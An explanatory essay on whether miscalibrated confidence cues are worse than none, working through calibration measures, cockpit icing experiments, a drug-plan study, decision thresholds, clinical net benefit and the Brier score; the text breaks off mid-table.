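# Is a miscalibrated confidence cue worse than no cue? Evidence from cockpit automation to chatbots

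## Confidence cues, calibration and the baselines that matter

Many machines that give advice can also estimate how likely each piece of advice is to be right. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot for the cabin bag weight limit on tomorrow's flight, and it replies, "10 kilograms, 90% sure". The traveller can pack to ten kilograms, spend a few minutes finding the airline's own page, or ignore the reply and go by memory. If replies marked 90% are right nine times in ten, packing straight away is probably sensible, because a small risk of a fee at the gate may not justify the search. If they are right only half the time, a traveller who packs straight away because of the 90% figure has skipped a search that was worth making.

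Would the bare reply, "10 kilograms", have been more useful? Engineers faced this question before chatbots, with cockpit systems that helped pilots deal with icing. It is harder to answer than it looks, mostly because people mean different things by "a wrong cue" and "no cue".

### What counts as a confidence cue

A confidence cue is a statement or display of how likely the machine's advice is to be right in a particular case. It need not be a number. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give "I'm not sure" and "I'm 70% sure" as two ways a language model can express its certainty in text.

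The cue is separate from the advice. In the traveller's case, the advice is "10 kilograms" and the cue is "90% sure", and either can be wrong without the other. If the cue is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred replies marked "90% sure" will be wrong, and each will look like a faulty cue to whoever paid the fee. One confident mistake is therefore weak evidence that a cue is miscalibrated, and it takes a series of cases to show that it is.

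The cue is also separate from the system's overall reliability, which is one figure for everything the system does. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) makes this distinction for machine-learning models. A developer can state a model's accuracy from earlier tests, or a user can observe it in practice, but that figure gives little insight into whether any single prediction is right. If a chatbot gets 70% of luggage questions right, the 70% is an average across easy and obscure questions.

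### Calibration and discrimination in ten answers

Suppose the chatbot answers ten questions and gets seven right. Here are two cues that might come with those same ten answers.

| Answers | Right or wrong | Flat cue | Graded cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 70% | 95% |
| 6 and 7 | right | 70% | 85% |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 70% | 85% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often advice at that level is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which is that a fraction *p* of all predictions made with confidence *p* should be correct, for every value of *p*. For example, about eighty of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

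A flat cue that shows 70% confidence for each of ten answers is perfectly calibrated if seven are right, but it doesn't help the reader decide which of the ten to check.

The graded cue is badly calibrated. The answers marked 95% are all correct, so the cue is slightly underconfident there (stated confidence is below the actual rate of correct answers). Only two of the five answers marked 85% are correct, so at that level it is grossly overconfident (stated confidence is above the actual rate). Still, a traveller who looked up only the answers marked 85% would catch all three mistakes and make two unnecessary searches.

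The graded cue has discrimination, which the flat cue lacks. Discrimination is how well a cue separates right advice from wrong, whatever numbers it uses. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random ranking would give 0.5. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The graded cue gives the right answer higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6, so its AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. The flat cue ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

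Subtracting fifty points from every percentage in the graded column would not change its AUROC, which depends only on how the percentages rank the answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since language models' self-reported percentages are often mis-scaled. The measure suits someone who only wants to know which answers to check first, but it hides the mis-scaling from someone who reads "85%" and believes it.

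### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. No finite set of answers can test the definition of perfect calibration at every value of *p*, so Guo and colleagues sort the answers into equal-width bands of confidence, take the gap in each band, and weight it by the band's share of the answers:

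ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

With bands ten points wide, the graded cue fills two of them, with five answers each:

ECE = 0.5 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.25

So the stated confidence is off by 25 points on average. This is more than the 20-point gap between the cue's average confidence (90%) and the chatbot's accuracy (70%). ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the small underconfidence at the top doesn't offset the overconfidence below it. The flat cue has an ECE of zero.

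The result depends on the choice of bands. With bands twenty points wide, all ten graded answers fall into one, and the ECE drops to |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20 although the cue hasn't changed. (Ten answers are also far too few for a real estimate.) A more serious problem is that ECE ranks the flat cue above the graded one. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Model B is right on 80%, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A has the lower ECE, but only Model B's confidence helps identify which answers to trust.

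Real systems can also do better on one of the two properties than on the other. *System Switch* (2026) compares models on a set of 600 commands, and the best-calibrated of those without task-specific training rank only in the middle on AUROC. Three others are heavily underconfident, with an average confidence between 31% and 42% even though they are right about 60% of the time.

An engineer can repair the graded cue by relabelling it, printing 100% wherever it now gives 95% and 40% wherever it gives 85%. On these ten answers, the ECE falls to zero and the AUROC stays at 0.86. Histogram binning, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues review, works much like this. It replaces each score with the success rate of predictions in the same score band on a separate set of examples. Relabelling can't make the flat cue separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer would still get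 the same label.

Readers can do the same repair in their heads if they know it's needed. A face-value reader, who treats the stated confidence as the true probability, might look up any answer below 80%. Nothing in the graded column is below 80%, so this reader accepts all ten answers and ends up with three mistakes. A reader who sees the same cue but has learned that 85% is a bad sign from this particular chatbot looks up five answers and makes no mistakes.

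Researchers in this field use the word calibration in several senses, which causes confusion. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call a person's trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. In that sense the second reader above is well calibrated, even though the chatbot is not. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, apply the word to single cases: a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence counts as calibrated, and the reverse counts as miscalibrated. That is closer to discrimination, and they equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity. Under the standard definition a single case cannot be miscalibrated, because a calibrated cue is wrong in a tenth of the cases where it shows 90% confidence.

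### Misuse and disuse

A wrong cue does harm through how people respond to it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined two harmful responses to automation, misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect or underuse). They were writing about whole systems rather than confidence cues, and they attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each response. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

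When advice arrives one case at a time, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice. The traveller who accepts all ten of the chatbot's answers, three of which are wrong, commits three misuses and no disuse, while one who ignores all ten commits seven disuses and no misuse. Overconfidence should, on the face of it, produce more misuse, and underconfidence more disuse.

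Neither word implies that the person was foolish. Accepting advice that is right 95% of the time is usually sensible, even though it will count as misuse about one time in twenty. The two errors also have different consequences. Someone who trusts a wrong luggage limit may have to pay a fee, while someone who distrusts a correct one may leave a jumper at home needlessly. Checking avoids both errors if the check is reliable, but it takes time, so a cue can do harm without adding any mistakes if it leads people to check information that was already correct.

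### Worse than which nothing?

"Worse than nothing" can mean three comparisons, and they can give different verdicts on the same cue.

The unaided baseline is how well people do with no advice, which for the traveller means relying on memory alone. The no-cue baseline is how well they do with the same advice but no confidence attached. In a third baseline, people get the advice and are told once how reliable the system is overall ("this chatbot gets about 70% of such questions right"), but not how likely it is to be right in the case at hand.

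The first two can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the traveller would get five of the ten questions right alone. Given the chatbot's bare answers, the traveller accepts most of them, looks up a couple that seem odd, and gets eight right. Given the same answers with overconfident percentages, the traveller stops looking things up and gets seven right. The advice and cue together add two correct answers compared with no aid, but adding the cue to the advice loses one. Anyone who measured only the five and the seven would report an improvement, all of which came from the advice.

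The flat cue illustrates most clearly why the third comparison is needed. Putting "70%" on all ten answers conveys only the chatbot's overall reliability. This could still help a traveller who had assumed that the chatbot was nearly always right, and the cue would then beat the no-cue baseline, but stating the figure once at the start would have helped as much. Only a comparison with people who already know the overall figure isolates what case-by-case confidence information adds. The cockpit experiments on icing made that comparison.

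Many studies lack a no-cue baseline. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to name the city in a photograph, showed them an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, then let them answer again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. No group saw the suggestion by itself. Fregosi and colleagues, who note that earlier work typically assumed well-calibrated confidence, also compared people's answers before and after advice, and labelled every piece of advice as high, medium or low confidence. Designs like these can show that a miscalibrated cue does worse than a well-calibrated one, but not whether it does worse than no cue. Li and colleagues consider hiding miscalibrated scores, but object that this would lose the benefits of showing uncertainty.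 They may be right, but their data cannot settle the question without a no-cue group.

A group without the confidence cue is not hard to add. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers used three image classifiers of different accuracy and showed their confidence to some participants but not others. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the cue, because participants who had it also saw the classifier's second and third choices. They saw several candidate answers shaded in darker or lighter green, while the other participants saw only the top candidate.

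A confidence cue can help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), but it can also mislead them when stated confidence differs from the actual rate of right answers (miscalibration). The question is how large that difference must be, and in which direction, before the harm outweighs the benefit and showing the cue leads to worse results than leaving it out, counting both mistakes and time spent checking. The comparison should use the same people, task and advice.

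## What the cockpit experiments tested and found

Ice on the wings or tail changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots have trouble judging how much. In a survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detect ice mainly by looking for it. That doesn't work well at night, or for the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to develop a system that would compare how the aircraft is flying with how it should fly without ice, estimate the effect of the ice, and show the result in the cockpit.

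Of the two experiments in this line of work, one tested what happens when such a system is wrong about the ice, and the other tested what happens when pilots can see how confident it is. Neither tested whether pilots with a wrong confidence display do worse than pilots with none, though it is easy to misremember the two as a single finding that they do.

### Wrong information about the ice

Sarter and Schroeder published the experiment on wrong information in 2001, and Bragg and colleagues summarise it. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, split evenly into three groups, each flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator. They met wing ice on eight approaches, tailplane ice on eight, and no ice on four. The baseline group had no icing aid. The second group had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, and the third had a command display, which recommended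 an action. The information was right 70% of the time.

Wing and tailplane stalls need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a stalled wing, but pulls back and retracts the flaps for a stalled tailplane.

Pilots with either display did better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of how often pilots stalled: 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

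Sarter and Schroeder don't say which display the graph covers. They present it as an example of a pattern that held for both displays, so the bars could show the status group, the command group or the two pooled. (The unrounded figure, 88.89%, is eight ninths, which would fit a single group of nine pilots, but many other counts give the same fraction.) Quoting 89% as the stall rate for one display is therefore a guess. The missing label matters because Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more harm with the command display, and also when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

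Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be better when the pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favour the status display when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or when there is time to think, because it led to fewer errors when the information was inaccurate.

In all of this, the advice was inaccurate (the location of the ice or the recommended action), not a confidence cue. The baseline pilots had no icing information of any kind, so the 89% is evidence that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. It is not evidence that a wrong confidence cue is worse than no cue, though it does show how much can depend on whether a pilot accepts a particular piece of advice.

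### How accurate the icing aid had to be

The three stall rates allow a rough calculation that Bragg and colleagues don't make. If the aid is right on 70% of approaches, the average stall rate with the aid is

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% = 12.7% + 26.7% ≈ 39%

The baseline stall rate, without the aid, was 30%. On these figures, pilots would have stalled less often with the aid switched off, even though it was right more than twice as often as it was wrong.

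The reason is a lopsided trade. Accurate information lowered the stall rate by about 12 points, from 30% to 18%, while inaccurate information raised it by about 59 points, from 30% to 89%. One wrong message therefore cancels the benefit of about five right ones. The aid breaks even when its accuracy *p* satisfies

*p* × 11.92 = (1 − *p*) × 58.89

which gives *p* ≈ 0.83. Below about 83% accuracy, an aid with these stall rates does more harm than good.

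That number depends on three assumptions. The first is that the approaches with inaccurate information were otherwise no harder than the rest. If wrong information coincided with unfamiliar or sudden icing, the conditions account for some of the 89%. The second is that pilots would treat a more accurate aid in the same way. They probably wouldn't, because pilots who knew an aid was right 83% of the time might follow it more readily, and so stall less often when it was right and more often when it was wrong. The third is that stalls are the only outcome that matters.

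The 39% figure also depends on the aid having been right on 70% of the approaches used for the graph. Four of the 20 approaches had no ice. If the aid was right on all four, and on 14 of the 20 overall, it was right on only 10 of the 16 icy approaches, and the average stall rate across those 16 would be about 45%. The break-even point would not change, because it depends only on the three stall rates.

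I would put less weight on the exact 83% than on the verdict at 70%.

A 70%-accurate aid would match the baseline if the stall rate with inaccurate information were about 58% instead of 89%. An error that large seems unlikely, but it is possible with nine pilots in a group.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) gives a more general account of how an aid can worsen a person's performance. In its model, a person looks for a signal with help from an alert, and each has a sensitivity, *d*′, which measures how well they tell a signal from noise. The person responds to the alert by changing how much evidence they require before deciding a signal is present. Trust is the size of that change divided by the best possible change, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. When the ratio is near zero, the pair does about as well as the person alone. When it is large, the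 pair does about as well as the aid alone, which is worse than the person alone if the aid is much less sensitive. Trusting a poor aid too little does no further harm.

The model fits the pilots in the icing experiment only loosely, because avoiding a stall isn't a yes-or-no detection task, and a wrong recommendation can prompt a harmful action that the pilot would never have considered alone. Even so, one remedy that follows from the model is to help people trust the aid less in cases where it performs poorly.

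### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence

Bragg and colleagues had already included a panel for continuously updated reliability in their cockpit display design. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether such information helps. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with an icing aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also received updated information about the aid's confidence.

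Price (2012) adds in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the overall reliability was 70%. The updated display showed the aid's confidence for the current case and the previous four, so pilots could see a trend.

The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the group with only the overall figure made about twice as many errors on the main task. That group was also more prone to misuse the aid, especially under a high workload.

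Pilots with the updated display were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This suggests a confidence cue can help even after someone has accepted bad advice. A pilot who knows the aid's confidence was low has reason to suspect the diagnosis when the aircraft fails to recover, and may still have time to try something else.

Both groups had an overall reliability figure, so the advantage plausibly came from the case-by-case information. But the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether pilots would do better with the aid and its cue than with neither. Halving the 39% from the earlier calculation wouldn't reliably show that the cue brought stalls down to about 20%, below the 30% baseline, because the pilots and approaches were different and Price's "errors" may not all have been stalls.

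There is also some doubt about how much attention the display took. Pilots in both groups had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that a task every pilot failed can't show a difference between the groups, which seems right.

### What pilots did with low confidence

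Many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reviews the experiment before reporting a null result of its own. This strategy led to disuse of the aid when low-confidence advice was correct.

Rejecting all low-confidence advice can be a good strategy. Suppose that three in ten pieces of such advice are right. A pilot who rejects all ten avoids seven wrong recommendations and loses three good ones. At the stall rates from the 2001 experiment, this prevents far more stalls than it causes, because following wrong information raises the stall rate about five times as much as following right information lowers it. If a pilot who ignores the advice stalls 30% of the time, as the baseline group did, following it makes sense only when it is at least 83% likely to be right. This threshold is the same as the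 break-even accuracy for the whole aid.

The rule works only if the stated confidence is accurate, as it was in this experiment. Price quotes McGuirl and Sarter's definition of system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Because neither group saw a false confidence cue, the result supports giving pilots accurate confidence information but does not show how inaccurate information would have affected them.

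In a rough example based on the earlier stall rates, overconfidence raises the stall rate by about 16 points and underconfidence by about 8. Suppose a display shows 90% for advice that is right only 60% of the time. A pilot who takes the display at face value follows the advice, since 90% is above the threshold, and stalls on about 46% of such approaches (0.60 × 18% + 0.40 × 89%), compared with 30% if the pilot had ignored it. If the display instead shows 60% for advice that is right 95% of the time, the pilot ignores the advice and stalls on 30% of approaches, compared with about 22% if the pilot had followed it.

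Those harms are measured against the pilot's best available choice, but pilots with no cue may do much worse than that. Bragg and colleagues mention no confidence cue in the 2001 experiment, and pilots stalled on 89% of approaches when the information was wrong. Presumably most of them were already following it. An overconfident cue can't do much further harm to pilots who accept nearly everything, but it can do more to those who would otherwise have checked.

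### A false confidence cue outside the cockpit

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss also gave people a confidence level for each case. They asked 41 students to find enemy targets in simulated radar images, with an aid that showed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present. At each level, exactly that share of the images contained a target, so the cue was calibrated. The students still reported more targets that weren't there as confidence rose. With clear images, they did so on 63% of the target-free trials at 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. This increase in one kind of error doesn't show that the cue made decisions worse overall, because someone who answers "target" every time the aid shows 75% will be right three times out of four.

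Price did falsify the confidence cue, but in a task unrelated to aviation. One hundred adults aged 18 to 27 chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15, and had 45 seconds for each choice. An aid suggested a plan, and they could agree, disagree, or look at some alternatives first. Four groups saw the aid's confidence displayed as a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a cartoon-like face. A fifth group, the no-cue baseline, saw the same suggestions without a confidence display.

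Each participant made 60 choices in two blocks of 30. In the honest block, suggestions at 25%, 50% and 75% confidence were right 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. In the false block, suggestions were right 67% of the time at every level. The false cue therefore did not discriminate between right and wrong suggestions, and its stated confidence was off by 42, 17 and 8 points at the three levels, or about 22 on average. Price told participants that both systems were mostly reliable, but not how they differed.

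In the false block, the groups with a display chose the correct plan about 78% of the time, averaged over the three levels, compared with 80% for the group without one. In the honest block, the display groups chose correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 69% without a display. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small, at about two points. Only 20 people had no display, and Price's planned analysis found no difference between the display groups and the group without one.

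Price nevertheless concludes that showing 25% confidence for advice that was right 67% of the time led to distrust and lower accuracy. People with a display did agree less readily with suggestions marked 25%. The trouble is that people without a display did much the same. Price scored agreement from 1, for rejecting a suggestion outright, to 4, for accepting it at once, with these averages in the false block:

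| Confidence assigned to the suggestion | Suggestions that were right | Agreement, with display | Agreement, no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 2.65 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 67% | 3.38 | 3.54 |
| 75% | 67% | 3.13 | 2.99 |

The group in the last column never saw the percentages, so something else must have made its members warier of the suggestions in the top row. Those questions may have been harder, or the suggestions less plausible. The same factor probably affected the groups with a display as well, so the false cue can explain little of their caution.

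People may also have had little need of the cue, because they could compare each suggestion with the table in front of them. Even without a display, they looked at alternatives more often when the aid was less reliable. A pilot who can't see the tailplane has no similar way to check a diagnosis. Price's false cue was also mostly underconfident, with large errors at 25% and 50% and only a small overstatement at 75%. It could hardly have produced the more dangerous mistake in the icing example, where the pilot acts on a wrong diagnosis because the display shows high confidence in it.

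## When a wrong cue costs more than it gives

No experiment so far has shown how inaccurate stated confidence can be before people would do better without it. Simple arithmetic gives that limit for a reader who believes whatever figure the cue shows. Real people may discount or ignore a cue, so the arithmetic describes the effect of a wrong cue when nobody corrects for it.

### Follow or ignore

Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and an adviser is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A person working alone would be right on 60% of each. In each case, the person either follows the advice or uses their own judgement.

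With no cue, someone who knows the overall figure should always follow, because 70% beats 60%. A calibrated cue lets them do better. They follow on the easy half, rely on themselves on the hard half, and get the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. Here is how some wrong cues compare:

| Cue | Stated, easy half | Stated, hard half | What the reader does | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | always follows | 70% |
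| Calibrated | 90% | 50% | follows on the easy half | 75% |
| Overconfident | 100% | 80% | always follows | 70% |
| Underconfident | 55% | 45% | never follows | 60% |
| Swapped | 50% | 90% | follows on the hard half | 55% |

The overconfident cue does no harm compared with no cue, because this reader was going to follow the adviser anyway, but it doesn't add the five points that a good cue would have. The underconfident cue loses ten points, which leaves the reader no better off than without an adviser. The swapped cue is worse than having no adviser, even though its average stated confidence matches the adviser's 70% accuracy.

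An overconfident cue can be worse than no cue. Suppose the adviser is right on only 70% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, or 50% overall. Without a cue, the reader should ignore the adviser and get 60%. A calibrated cue raises that to 65%. A cue that shows 90% on the easy half and 65% on the hard half leads the reader to follow all the advice and get 50%, ten points worse than no cue. An underconfident cue does no harm here, because the reader would have ignored the advice anyway.

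So overconfidence harms only people who would otherwise have been sceptical. If an overstated figure is still below 60%, the true rate is even lower, and ignoring the advice is right. The cue can only cause people to follow advice they should ignore, and people who always follow the advice already make that mistake. By the same reasoning, underconfidence harms only people who would otherwise have followed the advice.

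### Accept or check

People who use a chatbot can usually check its answer. Let *L* be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check, and assume that a check always finds and fixes an error. Accepting an answer that is right with probability *q* costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, while checking costs *c* every time. The reader should therefore accept when

*q* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If the fee at the gate is €50 and the traveller values the search at €5, the threshold is 90%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the weather forecasting version of this rule, in which someone who can pay *C* to avoid a loss *L* should do so when the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. Here, a wrong answer corresponds to the bad weather, and the search is the precaution.

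Suppose the cue states *q* when the true rate at that level is *p*, and call the threshold *t*. If *q* and *p* are on the same side of *t*, the reader still makes the right choice, so the miscalibration does no harm. If *q* is above *t* and *p* is below it, the reader accepts an answer that was worth checking, and the extra loss is (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* = (*t* − *p*)*L*. If *q* is below *t* and *p* is above it, the reader checks needlessly, and the extra loss is (*p* − *t*)*L*. In both cases *t* lies between *p* and *q*, so the extra loss is at most |*q* − *p*|*L*, the gap between the stated and true rates times the loss from an error.

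If a cue shows 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time, it costs the traveller an extra €5 per answer. The upper bound on this extra cost is €7.50 per answer.

The average loss across all cases is at most *L* times the expected calibration error, when that error is computed separately for each stated confidence level rather than in bands. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, put the limit at twice the expected calibration error for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The factor of two covers decisions where the payoff of both options depends on the outcome. Here the factor is one, because the payoff of checking is the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

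A needless check costs at most *c*, or €5 for the traveller, while skipping a needed check can cost up to *L* − *c*, or €45. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model where people choose how long to check. If errors are common enough to be worth looking for, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten leads to almost five times as much loss as overestimating it by the same factor.

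Lijo also tested something close to a face-value reader, a Claude model reviewing AI-written briefs. Each brief had nine financial figures, and the model could look up the true values. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In fact, 30% did. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no errors got through. When Lijo told it 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors, a net loss of 114 minutes. The formula above gives a loss of 153 minutes for a reviewer that skips every check, so the result is roughly as expected for one that skipped most of them. The 3% was a single figure for all the briefs, not a confidence cue for each one, but the reviewer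 faced the same choice.

The bound applies only when the reader knows nothing about the case beyond the cue. Suppose the loss from checking an answer is a quarter of *L*, the loss from accepting a wrong one, so the threshold for accepting an answer is 75%. The chatbot marks every answer 80% and is right 80% of the time. The traveller half-remembers some luggage limits. Half the answers fit the memory, and these are right 95% of the time, while the others are right 65% of the time. Without the cue, the traveller accepts the answers that fit and checks the rest, for an average loss of 0.15*L*. A traveller who applies the 80% to every answer stops checking, and the average loss rises to 0.20*L*. The cue does harm even though it is perfectly calibrated, because the traveller relies on it instead of on better information.

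Combining the two sources doesn't always solve the problem. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that with some perfectly calibrated cues, people can't make the best decisions if they do the natural thing and rely more on the advice as confidence rises.

### When a risk model does harm in medicine

Doctors face the same problem with models that estimate a patient's risk. They treat, or order a further test, when the risk exceeds some threshold *t*, and they want to know whether the model improves on treating everyone or treating no one. The usual measure is net benefit:

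net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a risk threshold of 20%, each unnecessary treatment has a weight of one quarter, so treating one patient who needs it offsets four unnecessary treatments. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, call a model clinically harmful when its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

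For advice, "the advice is right" replaces "the patient has the disease" and "follow" replaces "treat", so the two default policies are always following and always ignoring. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the exact condition for beating each of them. A cue beats always ignoring if the advice the reader follows is right more often than the threshold. It beats always following if the advice the reader rejects is right less often than the threshold. The swapped cue fails both tests, because the threshold was 60%, the advice followed was right 50% of the time and the advice rejected was right 90% of the time. The size of the error in the stated figures doesn't affect the result, which depends only on which side of the threshold they fall.

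Van Calster and Vickers simulated half a million patients for each combination of disease rate and model quality, then distorted the stated risks. Overestimated risks did harm at some treatment thresholds above the disease rate, and underestimated risks did harm at some thresholds below it. When the threshold is above the disease rate, the sensible default is to treat no one, so the doctor is in the same position as the sceptic in the follow-or-ignore example and can be misled by overconfidence. Harm was less common when the model distinguished well between patients with the disease and those without it.

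They also point to two models for prostate cancer that other researchers had tested on the same patients, 40.7% of whom had the disease. Both were harmful over a range of thresholds, which lay below that rate for the model that underestimated risk and above it for the model that overestimated risk.

A cue can also be too extreme, with the high figures too high and the low ones too low. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 Norwegian patients to build a model that predicted whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign. They then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common. Its estimates were too extreme, and it did worse than giving every patient the same verdict at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it no longer did worse at any threshold.

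The opposite fault, figures that cluster too closely around the average, never made a model harmful in the simulations. If each stated figure lies between the overall rate and the true rate for that level, the cue changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the overall rate and the stated figure. The true rate is then beyond the threshold too, so the change is right. A developer who doubts a cue's calibration could therefore pull every figure towards the overall accuracy. This would lose some of the benefit, but it's safe for readers who take the figures at face value and already know the overall accuracy.

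Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, think this definition of harm is too lenient, since a miscalibrated model can beat both default policies and still lose much of its potential value. That is a good reason to repair a cue but not to remove it, and a comparison with no cue informs the decision about removal.

### The break-even condition

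Hoessly's test requires a known threshold, but a chatbot's developer has to choose one cue for millions of people with different thresholds, and so needs some kind of average over them. The Brier score provides one. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. A stated 90% scores 0.01 when the advice is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so lower is better.

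At a level where the cue states *q* and advice is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the miscalibration at that level. The second is the unpredictability that would remain even if the cue stated *p* exactly. Averaged over all levels, the second term equals π(1 − π) − Var(*p*), where π is the adviser's overall accuracy and Var(*p*) is the variance of the true rates across levels. This gives the standard decomposition:

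Brier score with the cue = π(1 − π) + E(*q* − *p*)² − Var(*p*)

Without a cue, the reader assumes some fixed probability *b* that the advice is right. There is only one level, so the variance is zero:

Brier score without the cue = π(1 − π) + (*b* − π)²

The cue has the better score when

**E(*q* − *p*)² < Var(*p*) + (*b* − π)²**

The left side is the harm from miscalibration. On the right, Var(*p*) is the benefit of discrimination, which weather forecasters call resolution. It is large when the cue's levels separate cases into groups with very different accuracy. The last term is the benefit of correcting a reader's mistaken idea of the adviser's overall accuracy.

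With true rates of 90% and 50% on two equal halves, Var(*p*) is 0.2², or 0.04. If the reader already knows that the overall accuracy is 70%, the cue breaks even when it is off by 20 points at both levels. Other cases follow in the same way:

| True rates | What the reader assumes without a cue | Error at both levels that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% and 60% | 70% | 10 points |
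| 90% and 50% | 85% | 25 points |
| 80% and 60% | 85% | 18 points |

In the first row, the cue shows 70% for everything, which is 20 points too low on the easy half and 20 points too high on the hard half. It gives the reader no new information, so it should do exactly as well as no cue, and it does.

A cue can't overstate 90% by 20 points, because stated confidence can't exceed 100%. If it shows 100% on the easy half, it can show up to about 76% on the hard half before it becomes worse than no cue.

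The graded luggage cue from earlier showed 95% for five answers that were all right and 85% for five of which two were right. If those are the long-run rates, the miscalibration term is 0.1025 and the variance is 0.09, so the cue does slightly worse than no cue for a traveller who knows that the chatbot is right 70% of the time. It does better than no cue for a traveller who would otherwise have assumed a rate above about 81%, so even a badly overconfident cue can help someone who already trusts the chatbot too much.

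### Which stakes the Brier score assumes

The Brier score is proportional to the average avoidable loss among readers whose ratio of the effort of checking to the loss from an error, *L*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an answer with stated confidence *q* is right, readers whose ratio is below 1 − *q* check it needlessly, and their wasted effort averages *L*(1 − *q*)²/2 across all readers. If the answer is wrong, readers with higher ratios accept it, and their avoidable losses average *Lq*²/2 across all readers. Both averages are the squared error times *L*/2. Palmer and Richardson trace the link between this score and the value of forecasts to a 1966 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

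The even spread of readers' thresholds also explains why the loss grows with the square of the gap between stated and true confidence. A cue of 90% when the true figure is 70% misleads only readers whose thresholds fall between the two. Doubling the gap misleads twice as many readers and doubles their average loss, so the total loss quadruples.

No individual has an even spread of stakes, though. Take the cue that states 100% and 76% when the truth is 90% and 50%, which breaks even on average. For readers who know that the overall accuracy is 70%, and for whom a wrong answer costs €100, the average cost per answer is as follows:

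| Cost of a check | Accepts above | Cost without the cue | Cost with the cue |
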